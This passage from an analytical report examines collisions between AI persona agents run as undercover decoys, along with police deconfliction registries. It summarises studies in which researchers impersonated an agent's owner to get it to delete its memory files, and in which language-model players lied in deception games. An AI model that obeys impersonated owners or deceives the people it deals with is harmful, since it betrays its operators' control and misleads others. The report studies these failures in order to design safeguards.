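The department can correct part of its error by allowing for decoys from the start. Suppose it gives the stranger a 10 per cent chance of being an offender, 5 per cent of being another operator's decoy and 85 per cent of being an ordinary user, and that the decoy writes just like an offender. After four suggestive messages, the relative weights are 10 × 81 for an offender, 5 × 81 for a decoy and 85 for an ordinary user. The chance of an offender is then 810 / (810 + 405 + 85), or about 62 per cent.

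| Suggestive messages | Offender, if the department ignores decoys | Offender, if it allows for decoys | Decoy | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 1 | 25% | 23% | 12% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| 4 | 90% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The last three columns show the probabilities when the department allows for decoys. In general, if *p* is the initial chance of an offender, *d* the initial chance of a decoy and *n* the number of suggestive messages, then

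P(offender) = *p* / (*p* + *d* + (1 − *p* − *d*) / 3ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches *p* / (*p* + *d*). Here that is 10/15, so the estimate can never exceed two thirds. More messages make an ordinary user less likely, but an offender remains twice as likely as a decoy, as before the first message. Conversation alone therefore cannot distinguish an offender from a good decoy.

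The ceiling depends on the ratio of decoys to offenders. It is 91 per cent with one decoy for every ten offenders, and 50 per cent with equal numbers. Operators place their decoys where investigators search, so a department that used the national average ratio would overestimate the ceiling.

Less accurate imitations are easier to detect, though detection can take many messages. If decoys send suggestive messages only 2.5 times as often as ordinary users, each such message multiplies the odds that the stranger is an offender rather than a decoy by 1.2. Raising those odds from 2:1 to 20:1 takes 13 suggestive messages. If decoys are overeager and send them four times as often as ordinary users, each one lowers the odds instead. From the third suggestive message on, the stranger is more likely to be a decoy than an offender, and the chance of an offender never exceeds 40 per cent.

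Evidence that a decoy cannot easily imitate is more useful. If real sellers are ten times as likely as police decoys to hand over a working gun, one delivery raises the odds that the seller is real from 2:1 to 20:1, or about 95 per cent. But the department can get this evidence only by arranging a meeting, and if the seller is a decoy, two armed teams may turn up. Checking with other operators could settle the question before anyone meets.

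This ceiling helps fraud fighters. If a scammer cannot tell baiting agents from victims, their confidence that a contact is a real victim cannot exceed the share of real victims among their contacts. With three baiting agents for every victim, that limit is 25 per cent, however trusting the contact sounds. This fits the simulations by Satyam and colleagues, in which fraud became unprofitable once baiting agents were common enough.

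### Loops between programs that deceive nobody

Two programs can also get stuck in a loop when neither has a false identity. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. By the next day, each new copy cost nearly $2.8 million.

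Both sellers appeared to be using pricing software. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook needed this margin because it did not own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. At that rate, a price grows tenfold in just under ten days.

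The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. At 26.8 per cent a day, a price takes about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak, so if the loop started from a similar price, it probably ran for about seven weeks before anyone at either business stepped in. Pricing experts told Fortune (2020) that competing algorithms were one of four likely explanations for absurd prices online, so the case was probably not unique.

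The loop escalated because the product of the two factors was greater than one. If bordeebook had used any factor below about 1.0017, the price would have drifted down. Conversations between persona agents could similarly escalate if each agent answers with slightly more warmth or interest than it received, or fade if one of them responds with sufficiently less each time. But personas' instructions don't give these factors as numbers, so an operator cannot work out in advance whether a conversation will escalate or fade.

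Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits, provide a much larger sample of automated interactions. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) analysed all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted another bot 105 times on average, compared with three times for humans.

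These totals reflect the fact that bots make far more edits than people. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. But bots were more likely than humans to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart, and some of these exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the likely cause was that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most of these reverts were fights. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it, so they had expertise but also some stake in its reputation. They published their data and code so others could check the results.

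One of their examples is a pair of bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, that Tsvetkova's team had cited in interviews as being in conflict. Both maintained redirects, which send readers from alternative titles to the right article. In February 2009, an editor changed the spacing around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor restored the old title, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert, but both bots were using the same code to update redirects after human editors disagreed about punctuation.

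Across seven language editions, Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. In 93.9 per cent of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same article. They classified the reverts using the notes that bots attach to their edits, and about 96 per cent involved redirects or links between language editions. At most 4 per cent were conflicts, even counting every revert they could not classify. Their best estimate was about 0.5 per cent, or some 3,000 reverts. It includes only unexplained or clearly hostile reverts that happened within 180 days, between bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page.

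The two teams disagreed more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintain links between language editions, and believed the problem had ended after Wikipedia centralised those links in 2013. The reanalysis is more convincing on whether the bots were fighting, because it checked what the bots were doing. Anyone looking for deception spirals by counting long exchanges between agents could make the same mistake as the original study.

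Some of the loops were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept adding links in a long format to lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT restored them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. Cyberbot II still described these deletions as rescued sources in its notes, so a reader who trusted the notes would have missed the fault.

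Both loops ended when people noticed them and told a developer, although this took more than two years in Mathbot's case. Wikipedia requires bots to be approved and their operators to respond to complaints. But someone who notices two persona agents stuck in a loop has no operator to contact.

### AI agents with email and a chat server

Language models are much less predictable than pricing rules or editing bots. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents in a live laboratory setting in February 2026. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, a lasting memory and access to email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Unlike persona agents, these agents did not pose as people.

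The tests of loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

The agents Ash and Flux talked for about an hour, designed a procedure for coordinating their work, and then switched off the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going, even though their instructions contained no stopping rule. But Flux had also set up a task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The February text of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The later text replaces the nine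 days with one hour, which makes the result much less alarming.

In another test, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux saw its own earlier posts in the shared channel and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. Ash recognized the mistake but did not intervene. An agent can therefore misjudge who it is talking to even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

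False identities could do more damage. A researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. There, Ash followed the false owner's orders to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

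Two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected a false claim but checked it badly. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly treated the email as a trick. To check, they asked the Discord account's user, who replied that he was still Andy. An impostor would have said the same, so the reply was not evidence of who controlled the account. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account.

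An agent cannot identify a decoy by asking whether it is genuine, because a decoy and an offender will give the same answer. A recognition signal helps only if outsiders cannot copy it.

Doug and Mira did benefit from sharing information on another occasion. A researcher asked each agent separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. After both had summarised their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same approach on both. Mira promised to refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no record of the promise in its memory files. The two agents shared an owner and a channel, which persona agents from different operators normally lack.

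One incident outside the laboratory resembled a collision. A researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup with the researcher's approval. It later posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The team learned of the accusation from acquaintances, and the post has since disappeared. But the incident suggests that an agent looking for offenders can easily mistake someone else's experiment for a crime.

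Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, not measuring how often they occur. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, against the software's security advice. A more careful operator might avoid some of these problems.

### Games in which agents have a reason to lie

In a game, researchers know which agents benefit from lying and can repeat the same situation many times. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Each game had four to eight players, all controlled by the language model Llama 3.2. Most were crewmates, who win by completing tasks or voting out every impostor. The rest were impostors, who win by killing crewmates until the two groups are equal in number. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors speak in three rounds and then vote on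 whether to eject someone.

Another language model, Gemini, classified the players' statements. Equivocation, which is vague language that misleads without being strictly false, made up 91.2 per cent of the deceptive statements. Another 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods, 0.7 per cent concealed relevant facts, and Gemini could not classify the rest. Neither the type nor the amount of deception reliably predicted who won. Impostors won more often, mainly because their task was easier.

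Players equivocated more in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but part of the difference may reflect longer games, because more ejections require more meetings and therefore more talk.

The games also provide a measured ratio to compare with the invented ratio of three in the gun example. Statements of fact, such as alibis and accusations, made up 1.7 per cent of impostors' utterances and 0.5 per cent of crewmates' utterances. An impostor's utterance was therefore about 3.4 times as likely as a crewmate's to be a statement of fact, but only about one in 59 of the impostors' utterances was. The percentages are uncertain, because when Gemini sorted all the utterances three times, it gave the same label every time in only 41 per cent of cases.

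If persona agents behaved like these impostors, two of them might exchange vague, friendly messages for a long time without either producing clear evidence. This would waste effort but not escalate. However, Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, and newer models may lie more readily or skilfully.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, gpt-5-mini, in a game where every player could deceive the others. Twenty agents, each connected to about five neighbours, built industry and weapons and could attack one another for up to 40 turns. Industry and weapons used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

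In most versions of the game, the agents announced each turn whether they would attack next and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did, and counted every mismatch as a lie. The lie rate was 44 per cent when the instructions did not mention lying and 65 per cent when they explicitly allowed it. Most lies were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked a different player. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked, with such betrayals making up between 0.4 and 2 per cent of announcements.

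Some of these lies may have been changes of plan. An agent might announce an attack and then call it off because its target had acquired more weapons, and the researchers would still count the announcement as a lie. The rise from 44 to 65 per cent is better evidence of deception, since agents presumably had similar reasons to change their plans in both conditions.

In some games, the agents could also see how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions. This information left the overall lie rate about the same but made betrayals rarer. It also coincided with a fall in the share of games in which the biosphere collapsed, from 13 per cent to zero, even though the number of attacks hardly changed. The part of the biosphere that survived rose from 40 to 54 per cent when agents were not permitted to lie, and from 46 to 61 per cent when they were.

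The fall in collapses may depend on only a few games. A full game produces at most 800 announcements, and fewer if players drop out, so the 18,700 announcements probably came from a few dozen games.

This kind of memory would be harder to create for persona agents. In the game, each agent kept the same name, and the software had a complete record of its announcements and attacks. An operator can abandon one persona and start another, and other operators cannot see which promises a persona broke in private chats. They would need a shared record to compare its behaviour across conversations. Within a single conversation, however, an agent can keep its own record. If a baiting bot's contact has promised a bank account number ten times and never sent one, the bot has a good reason to stop.

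### What assigned roles leave out

Both games can show how a model behaves when it has an incentive to mislead, and how changing the rules affects that behaviour. Bhandary and colleagues could attribute the higher lie rate to explicit permission because they compared games with and without that permission. Field deployments seldom allow such comparisons. Neither game can show how often deployed personas meet or how long they would keep talking.

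Everyone who plays Among Us knows from the rules that some players are impostors. But a deployed decoy may not be instructed to consider that its contact could be another decoy, and in the gun example that omission raised the estimate from 62 to 90 per cent. Agents that play Among Us may therefore be more suspicious than decoys in the field.

The roles in these games also differ from those of two decoys. Among Us has a guilty party for the others to find. When two decoys meet, both are deceiving but neither is an offender, so any accusation of guilt is wrong. In the sustainability game, all the agents could mislead one another about their plans, but none pretended to be someone else.

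Each game also used the same model for every player and ended after a fixed number of turns or when one side won. In real encounters, operators choose different models and write different instructions, and a conversation ends only when somebody leaves it. A persona agent may also have a human supervisor who notices something odd, or one who wants results and urges it to continue.

A closer test would place two decoys, built on different models, in a simulated forum with ordinary users and offenders. The researchers would instruct each decoy to find offenders without warning it about the other. After every message, they would record each decoy's estimate of how likely its contact was to be an offender, along with its planned next action. They could then repeat the test with a warning that some contacts might be decoys, and measure whether the agents became more cautious or just took longer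 to mistake each other for offenders.

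## Registries that warn operators of overlapping operations

An operator cannot tell from conversation alone whether a contact is another operator's decoy. US police forces check by entering planned operations and suspects' details in shared registries, which alert both sides when two entries match. These registries were designed for human officers, and the evidence on how well they work comes from human operations.

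### Matching planned operations by time and place

Three American systems carry out event deconfliction. RISSafe belongs to the Regional Information Sharing Systems (RISS), a federally funded programme whose six regional centres help police forces share information. Case Explorer and SAFETNet belong to regional branches of the High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA) programme, which supports joint drug task forces in 33 regions. According to the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program 2026 Report to Congress* (2026), nine regions use RISSafe, 15 use Case Explorer and nine jointly run SAFETNet.

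Suppose a detective plans an undercover drug purchase in an apartment block at 3 p.m. on Thursday. The detective can enter the operation in RISSafe on a phone or computer, or contact a watch centre, which monitors entries around the clock. Mapping software checks the address, according to a RISS leaflet revised in 2020. The system then compares the time, date and place with those of other planned operations.

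If two entries are close enough, the system creates a conflict with its own identification number. In RISSafe, an alarm alerts watch centre staff, who notify both parties. Case Explorer and SAFETNet send emails instead, and a watch centre sometimes confirms that the officers received them. Officers do not need to know which system another team uses, because each new entry in one system also triggers a search of the other two. *Officer Safety Event Deconfliction Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), a guide from the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center, describes these steps.

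The notice contains the other officer's name and agency, a telephone number and an identification number for the event. It does not describe the operation, and RISSafe's users cannot browse one another's entries. The two officers are supposed to talk before either operation begins, and they decide how much to reveal and who should give way. In one Minnesota case, two task forces had planned separate drug purchases in the same apartment building, and an alert let them resolve the conflict beforehand.

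Event deconfliction would detect few encounters between persona agents. NCIRC defines an event as a planned operation that requires an officer to appear in person at a predetermined place, so a month of chat on Telegram does not qualify. RISSafe could not match the decoys in the gun example until both departments had planned a handover. An alert could then keep the two teams apart, but both departments would have wasted weeks of work.

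### What the conflict totals measure

According to an undated RISS fact sheet published by the Justice Department, police had entered more than 300,000 operations in RISSafe since it began, and the system had identified more than 100,000 conflicts. The sheet must date from between 2008 and 2017, because Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, dates RISSafe's nationwide introduction to 4 July 2008, and the sheet lists 17 watch centres, while OMB's *Regional Information Sharing Systems*, an entry in a federal inventory of spending programmes, lists 26 in 2017.

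The inventory also reports that RISSafe received entries on 224,500 events in 2019 and identified more than 25,000 conflicts. At that pace, 300,000 entries would take about 16 months, so the undated sheet probably describes the system's early years. RISSafe had 29 watch centres by 2024. The figure for Case Explorer is much smaller. W/B HIDTA's *WB HIDTA Performance Metrics 2025* (2026) reports 1,950 event deconflictions in 2025 for the Washington/Baltimore region, which owns that system.

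RISSafe found about one conflict for every three operations in its early years, but only one for every nine in 2019. The reason for the fall is not clear from the published figures. Police may have started entering more routine events, such as parades and funerals, or RISS may have changed its rules for what counts as a match.

In these systems, a conflict is a match between entries, and it may be harmless. NCIRC's *A Call to Action* (2013) tells officers to review each potential conflict to determine whether it is real. Two surveillance teams on the same street might watch different houses and never notice each other. The number of matches depends on how far apart two operations can be and still count as a match. If operations are spread evenly over a city, doubling that distance covers four times the area and produces about four times as many matches.

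Injury records also suggest that few conflicts would have ended in disaster. CNA, a research organisation, cites a count of 137 cases between 1856 and 2016 in which officers were injured because colleagues mistook them for offenders. That is less than one a year, compared with 25,000 conflicts in 2019. The count is probably incomplete, and it excludes ruined investigations and confrontations without injury. But injuries of this kind were rare for many decades before RISSafe existed, so the system cannot have prevented thousands of them a year.

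Nobody has a good estimate of how many harmful encounters the alerts prevented. Mapel (2014), a senior HSI agent, found in the master's thesis *Protecting Those Who Protect Us* that agencies reported both failed and successful deconfliction incompletely and inconsistently. Mapel proposed a new division within the US Attorneys' offices to oversee deconfliction and keep a national archive of these events.

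### Matching names, numbers and accounts

Target deconfliction suits persona agents better because it doesn't require a meeting place. The main federal system is the DEA's Deconfliction and Information Coordination Endeavor (DICE). An investigator enters a detail from a case, and DICE searches for the same detail in other investigations, but it does not compare planned events. If it finds a match, it notifies the investigators on both sides and gives them each other's contact information.

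DICE compares details including names, dates of birth, telephone numbers, email addresses, internet addresses, bank accounts and number plates, according to DEA (2025), which assesses the privacy risks of a related system. The DEA calls comparing names, dates of birth and sex "target deconfliction" and comparing the other details "investigative data deconfliction", and DICE does both. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Strategy and Efforts to Disrupt* (2020) reports that DICE also accepts bitcoin wallet addresses and monikers, the online names of suspects or covert officers.

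The related system, T-21, shows how an agency can make a check compulsory. HSI agents use it to tell the DEA about their drug investigations, which they previously did by email. An agent first searches DICE for a telephone number and receives an identification number for the search, then enters both numbers and the case number in T-21. T-21 accepts the investigation only if the details match a DICE search from the past 30 days. If the DEA has no investigation of its own, T-21 confirms this and records the agent's check.

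A compulsory check at the start of a case can miss later overlaps. If a persona agent meets a suspect on 1 March and another department takes an interest in that suspect on 10 March, a search on 1 March finds nothing. The persona's operator will hear of the overlap only if the registry keeps the first entry and compares it with new ones. Storing entries for only 24 hours, which let the FBI raid a home that HSI had already raided, would prevent this matching.

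Companies that trace cryptocurrency payments now offer similar services for digital wallets. TRM Labs' *TRM Launches Free Deconfliction Platform for Law Enforcement* (2025) describes a free service that lets verified police agencies check whether other agencies are interested in a wallet and register their own interest. It reports that more than 500 organisations had used the company's deconfliction features, with about 8,500 "deconfliction events" a month. TRM Labs does not define these events, so the number may include routine lookups as well as real overlaps. In one case, four agencies discovered that they were separately investigating the same criminal group.

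Another company lets investigators attach their contact details to a wallet address, where anyone who views the address can see them, according to Merkle Science's *Deconflicton* [sic]. This makes contact easy but reveals to every user which wallets an agency is watching. A third service, Deconflict.com, asks users to report wallet addresses and stores no personal information about suspects or victims, according to Police1, a news site for police officers.

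The growing number of services could cause missed overlaps. If one agency registers a wallet with TRM Labs and another registers it with Merkle Science, neither will learn of the other unless the companies exchange entries. The three event systems avoided this problem by searching one another's records.

### The audit of the FBI's dark web units

The best evidence on how fully investigators use a registry comes from the 2020 audit of the FBI's work on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to access. Covert FBI employees build false identities there and talk to suspects, much as persona agents do. In May 2014, the Justice Department had ordered all its law enforcement agencies to enter investigative data in DICE and other deconfliction systems.

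While reviewing undercover operations, the auditors found that different FBI field offices and agencies outside the Justice Department were investigating some of the same data, including suspects' monikers, shipping addresses and the monikers of the FBI's own covert employees. Multiple FBI field offices, the DEA, the Postal Inspection Service and the Department of Homeland Security were all pursuing one suspect's moniker. The audit does not count these overlaps or describe their outcomes, but it does show that human investigators' false identities had turned up in other investigators' cases.

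To test how well the units followed the 2014 order, the auditors picked 95 pieces of data from seven of the units' 24 undercover operations and looked for them in DICE. They found proper entries for 45, or 47 per cent.

| FBI unit | Items checked | Properly entered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Hi-Tech Organized Crime (mainly drugs) | 52 | 31 | 60% |
| Major Cyber Crimes | 19 | 6 | 32% |
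| Child exploitation | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Economic crimes | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All units | 95 | 45 | 47% |

The drug unit supplied more than half of the items, which raised the overall share. The share for the other four units together was 14 of 43, or 33 per cent. The auditors chose the sample by judgement and warned that its results do not apply to the FBI's dark web work as a whole. Several units also had very few items in the sample, so a zero is evidence of a problem in that unit but does not show that the unit never entered anything.

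Three units commented on the gaps in their use of DICE. An official in the drug unit did not know why field offices were leaving out covert shipping addresses. The unit had sent them a reminder in April 2019. An official in the cyber crime unit said its staff created so many monikers that entering them all was difficult, and that some field offices had never heard of DICE. The child exploitation unit considered itself the only Justice Department unit in its field and said it regularly checked with other US agencies directly.

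In its response to the draft audit, the child exploitation unit also argued that DICE was a poor tool for its work because it did not cover HSI, foreign police forces or the many state and local task forces that investigate crimes against children online. The auditors accepted the point about foreign forces but replied that agencies outside the Justice Department did use DICE and that HSI was under a nearly identical order to do so. They did not specifically address the state and local task forces.

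A registry is of limited use to a unit whose operations are most likely to overlap with those of outsiders who cannot use it. But each unit that doesn't use the registry for this reason makes it less useful to everyone else. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended a formal process to ensure that FBI staff enter dark web data, and the FBI agreed.

The cyber crime unit's staff were already struggling to register the identities that people created by hand. Software can create identities much faster, so a registry that relies on manual entry will probably become less complete as more operators adopt persona agents.

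### Why partial use misses most overlaps

A registry can match two operations only if both are in it. If each side enters an operation with probability *p*, and the two decisions are independent, the chance of finding an overlap is

*p* × *p* = *p*²

With the audit's 47 per cent, this gives 0.47 × 0.47, or about 22 per cent, so the registry would miss nearly four out of five overlaps even though it held almost half of the data.

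| Share of operations each side enters | Share of overlaps found |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 47% | 22% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 90% |

The share of overlaps that the registry finds between two units is the product of the shares of operations that each unit enters. On the audit's figures, the registry would find 53 per cent of overlaps between the weapons and drug units, 19 per cent of those between the drug and cyber crime units, and none that involved the child exploitation unit. These figures illustrate the effect but do not estimate how many overlaps the FBI missed, because the sample was not random.

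The result also depends on which teams overlap. If all overlaps were between teams in the same unit, in proportion to the items the auditors checked, the registry would find about 29 per cent of them. This is higher than 22 per cent because teams with good habits would mostly overlap with other teams with good habits.

Two investigations of the same suspect may also share several details, such as a moniker, a telephone number and a wallet. One match is enough to alert both sides. With three shared details and an independent 22 per cent chance of matching each one, the chance of at least one match is

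1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53

The chance is probably lower in practice, because a team that forgets to enter the moniker often forgets the wallet too. If each team enters either everything or nothing, extra details leave the chance at 22 per cent.

When many teams pursue one suspect, the registry is likely to reveal some of the overlap but not all of it. If five teams each have a 47 per cent chance of making an entry, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least two of them appear in the registry. Those teams would learn of each other but could still believe that nobody else was involved. The registry would reveal only about two of the ten possible pairs on average.

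An operator should therefore treat an empty search result with caution. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that a contact is another department's decoy, and that the other department registers 47 per cent of its decoys. An empty result lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.53) / (0.10 × 0.53 + 0.90) ≈ 5.6 per cent

The search has removed less than half of the risk. If 95 per cent of decoys were registered, an empty result would lower the risk to about 0.6 per cent.

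### A record for a persona agent

A registry for persona agents would need to record different information than RISSafe does, because a persona has no fixed location and may be active at any hour. Five kinds of information would be enough to find most overlaps and put the operators in touch.

| Field | What to enter | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator contact | A duty desk's number and a reference code | Lets another operator get an answer at any hour |
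| Accounts | Permanent account numbers, display names, telephone numbers, email addresses and wallets that the persona uses | Shows that someone else's suspect is a persona |
| Venues | Forums, channels and groups where the persona is active | Reveals that several operators are working in one place |
| Targets | Accounts, telephone numbers and wallets under investigation | Reveals that two operators have the same suspect |
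| Expiry date | The date when the record lapses unless the operator renews it | Removes abandoned personas |

Registry entries should include each account's permanent number because display names are easy to change. The laboratory agent Ash recognised an impostor when it compared Discord account numbers, but failed to do so in a new channel where it relied on the display name. When a persona moves from a social network to a private messenger, it gets a second account, which its operator must add to the registry for matching to keep working.

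The response to a match should depend on which field matched. If one operator's target is another operator's persona, the registry should alert both before either sends another message. If two operators share a target, they usually have time to talk to each other. A shared venue may require no response. Staff would learn to ignore alerts if they received one for every pair of personas in a large forum, so a weekly count of the operators active in each venue would be more useful.

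The record does not need the persona's character description, its messages or the reason for the investigation. The operators can discuss these by telephone, as RISSafe's users do. The record should not contain passwords either, because anyone who stole one could take over the persona's account. The DEA lists passwords for social media and darknet accounts among the information that T-21 may hold.

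Registering targets requires more care than registering personas. Anyone can post an operation in RISSafe without showing grounds to suspect a crime, but RISS staff review details of suspects before adding them to its intelligence database, which is subject to federal rules. A persona agent may talk to hundreds of people who have done nothing wrong. If its software recorded every contact as a target, the registry would become a list of such people whom the police had approached, including protesters in the case of a product like Overwatch. The software could instead check whether a new contact is a registered persona and store the contact as a target only after an investigator finds grounds for suspicion.

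A record's expiry date must also suit the length of the operation. DICE searches count for 30 days in T-21, but a conversation with a scammer can take almost that long to produce anything useful. If the software renewed each 30-day record while the persona was active, it would prevent gaps and still remove abandoned personas within a month.

### Registering personas automatically

An operator's software already has most of this information when it creates a persona, because it assigns the accounts, records who is responsible for the persona and often selects the venues. It could send the record to the registry before the persona writes its first message, and activate the persona only after the registry confirms receipt. Nobody would have to retype monikers, which would deal with the cyber crime unit's complaint, and even field offices that had never heard of the registry would be using it.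 This proposal has no record of use by which to judge it.

A simple calculation shows how much automatic registration could help when two personas are investigating each other. There are two ways to discover the collision. The first operator may check the second persona's account and find it in the registry, or the second operator may check the first persona's account. If *r* is the share of personas that operators register and *c* is the share of contacts that they check, the chance of discovery is

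1 − (1 − *r* × *c*)²

The formula assumes that all these decisions are independent. If operators register 47 per cent of personas and check 47 per cent of contacts, they discover 39 per cent of collisions. If the software registers every persona but people still decide which contacts to check, they discover 72 per cent. If the software also checks every new contact, they discover every collision, provided both operators use the registry and the account details are correct.

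These conditions are hard to meet. An officer can still open an account by hand and keep it out of the registry, as Carl Force would presumably have done with French Maid. A persona's software may also fail to recognise that two accounts belong to the same contact. Automation reduces forgotten entries, but it doesn't help with operators who haven't joined. If only a random half of operators join, the registry covers both sides of only a quarter of the encounters between operators.

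Many operators are not eligible to join today's registries. RISSafe serves criminal justice agencies, and TRM Labs admits only agencies that it has verified as law enforcement. Neither registry is open to a university team that poses as a customer to study illegal sellers, or to a volunteer who wastes scammers' time. Police could let outsiders register their personas without letting them search for others. The registry would then alert police when they investigated a researcher's persona, but researchers would get a warning only if the police chose to contact them. Propagandists and criminals who run persona agents would still not register them.

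### The risk of theft and misuse

A criminal group that obtained a complete list of covert identities could avoid every persona on it, feed false evidence to some of them and work out which police forces were interested in which markets. A single theft could expose every operation on the list, whereas a collision usually damages only one or two. Germany's federal government refused to reveal even the number of fake accounts its intelligence service runs, so it would be very unlikely to put their names on a list that others could search.

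Existing registries hold large amounts of sensitive data. *FOIA Cases*, a page from EPIC, a privacy group that has sought records about DICE, cites an older Reuters report that DICE held about one billion records. The DEA tries to limit the damage any one user can do. HSI agents can see only data that match their own search in T-21, and they cannot download the results. The system also logs who searched, when, for what and from which internet address.

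These limits make it harder for an insider to copy the whole registry, but an insider may not need all of it. A corrupt officer who works for a drug seller could search for each new customer's account name and warn the seller of any match. Such searches would have looked normal for Force and Shaun Bridges, the two corrupt agents in the Silk Road case, because of their positions. A log may reveal the pattern of searches afterwards, but by then the seller has dropped the suspicious customers.

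The registry could make this kind of search riskier by telling the persona's operator about each match and naming the officer who searched. An operator who received three notices about one officer with no relevant case would have reason to complain. The registry could also answer every match with just a duty desk's telephone number, whether the account belonged to a suspect or a persona. The officer would learn that some agency was interested in the account but would have to call to find out why. A seller who learned of that interest might still avoid the customer.

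Deleting personas from the registry soon after they are retired reduces what a thief can steal. Suppose operators create 1,000 personas a month and use each for three months. A registry that deletes retired personas holds about 3,000 at any time, while one that never deletes them holds 36,000 after three years. Deletion can cause problems later, because another agency may quote a retired persona's messages as evidence, as happened with informants' statements in the case against the NPD. Each operator could therefore keep its own offline archive of retired personas and answer questions from courts and prosecutors.

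The consequences of a theft also depend on whom the record exposes. Criminals who identify a human undercover officer may kill the officer, whereas if they identify an AI persona, the operator loses an account, its history and perhaps an investigation. A registry of AI personas is therefore less dangerous than a registry of undercover officers, as long as its records don't contain officers' names, their home telephone numbers or anything that leads to an informant. A record becomes more dangerous if an officer plans to meet a suspect in the persona's name, and the operator should then move it to a more restricted system.

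Adding persona records would create little extra risk for police forces that already share suspects' details through DICE, and the audit suggests that incomplete entries are a more immediate problem. Intelligence services have more to lose and less reason to trust a shared database. They may accept only an encrypted comparison in which each side keeps its own list, as may private operators who do not want to give their lists to the police.

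## Deciding who proceeds when operations overlap

A registry match shows two operators that their work overlaps, but it doesn't determine which of them should proceed. The American agencies that argued over the Saudi-backed jihadist forum knew of the conflict in advance and still settled it badly.

Suppose a county police force has a persona that poses as a retired teacher. On 1 March the persona starts chatting with a suspected investment fraudster. On 8 March a national fraud agency's persona, a widowed engineer, contacts the same suspect and makes faster progress. Within days the suspect sends it the address of a digital wallet for a first payment. On 15 March a registry finds that both operators have the same target and alerts them.

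### Four possible outcomes

The county could withdraw and give its messages to the agency. The county's persona should fade out, because a sudden disappearance just before the agency arrests the suspect or freezes a wallet could alert the suspect.

The two operators could instead merge their investigations under one supervisor. This is easier with persona agents than with human officers, because an operator can transfer an account with its character description and message history, and the same software can keep writing the replies. The operators would have to record exactly when control of the account passed from one to the other, since a court may ask who was responsible for a particular message.

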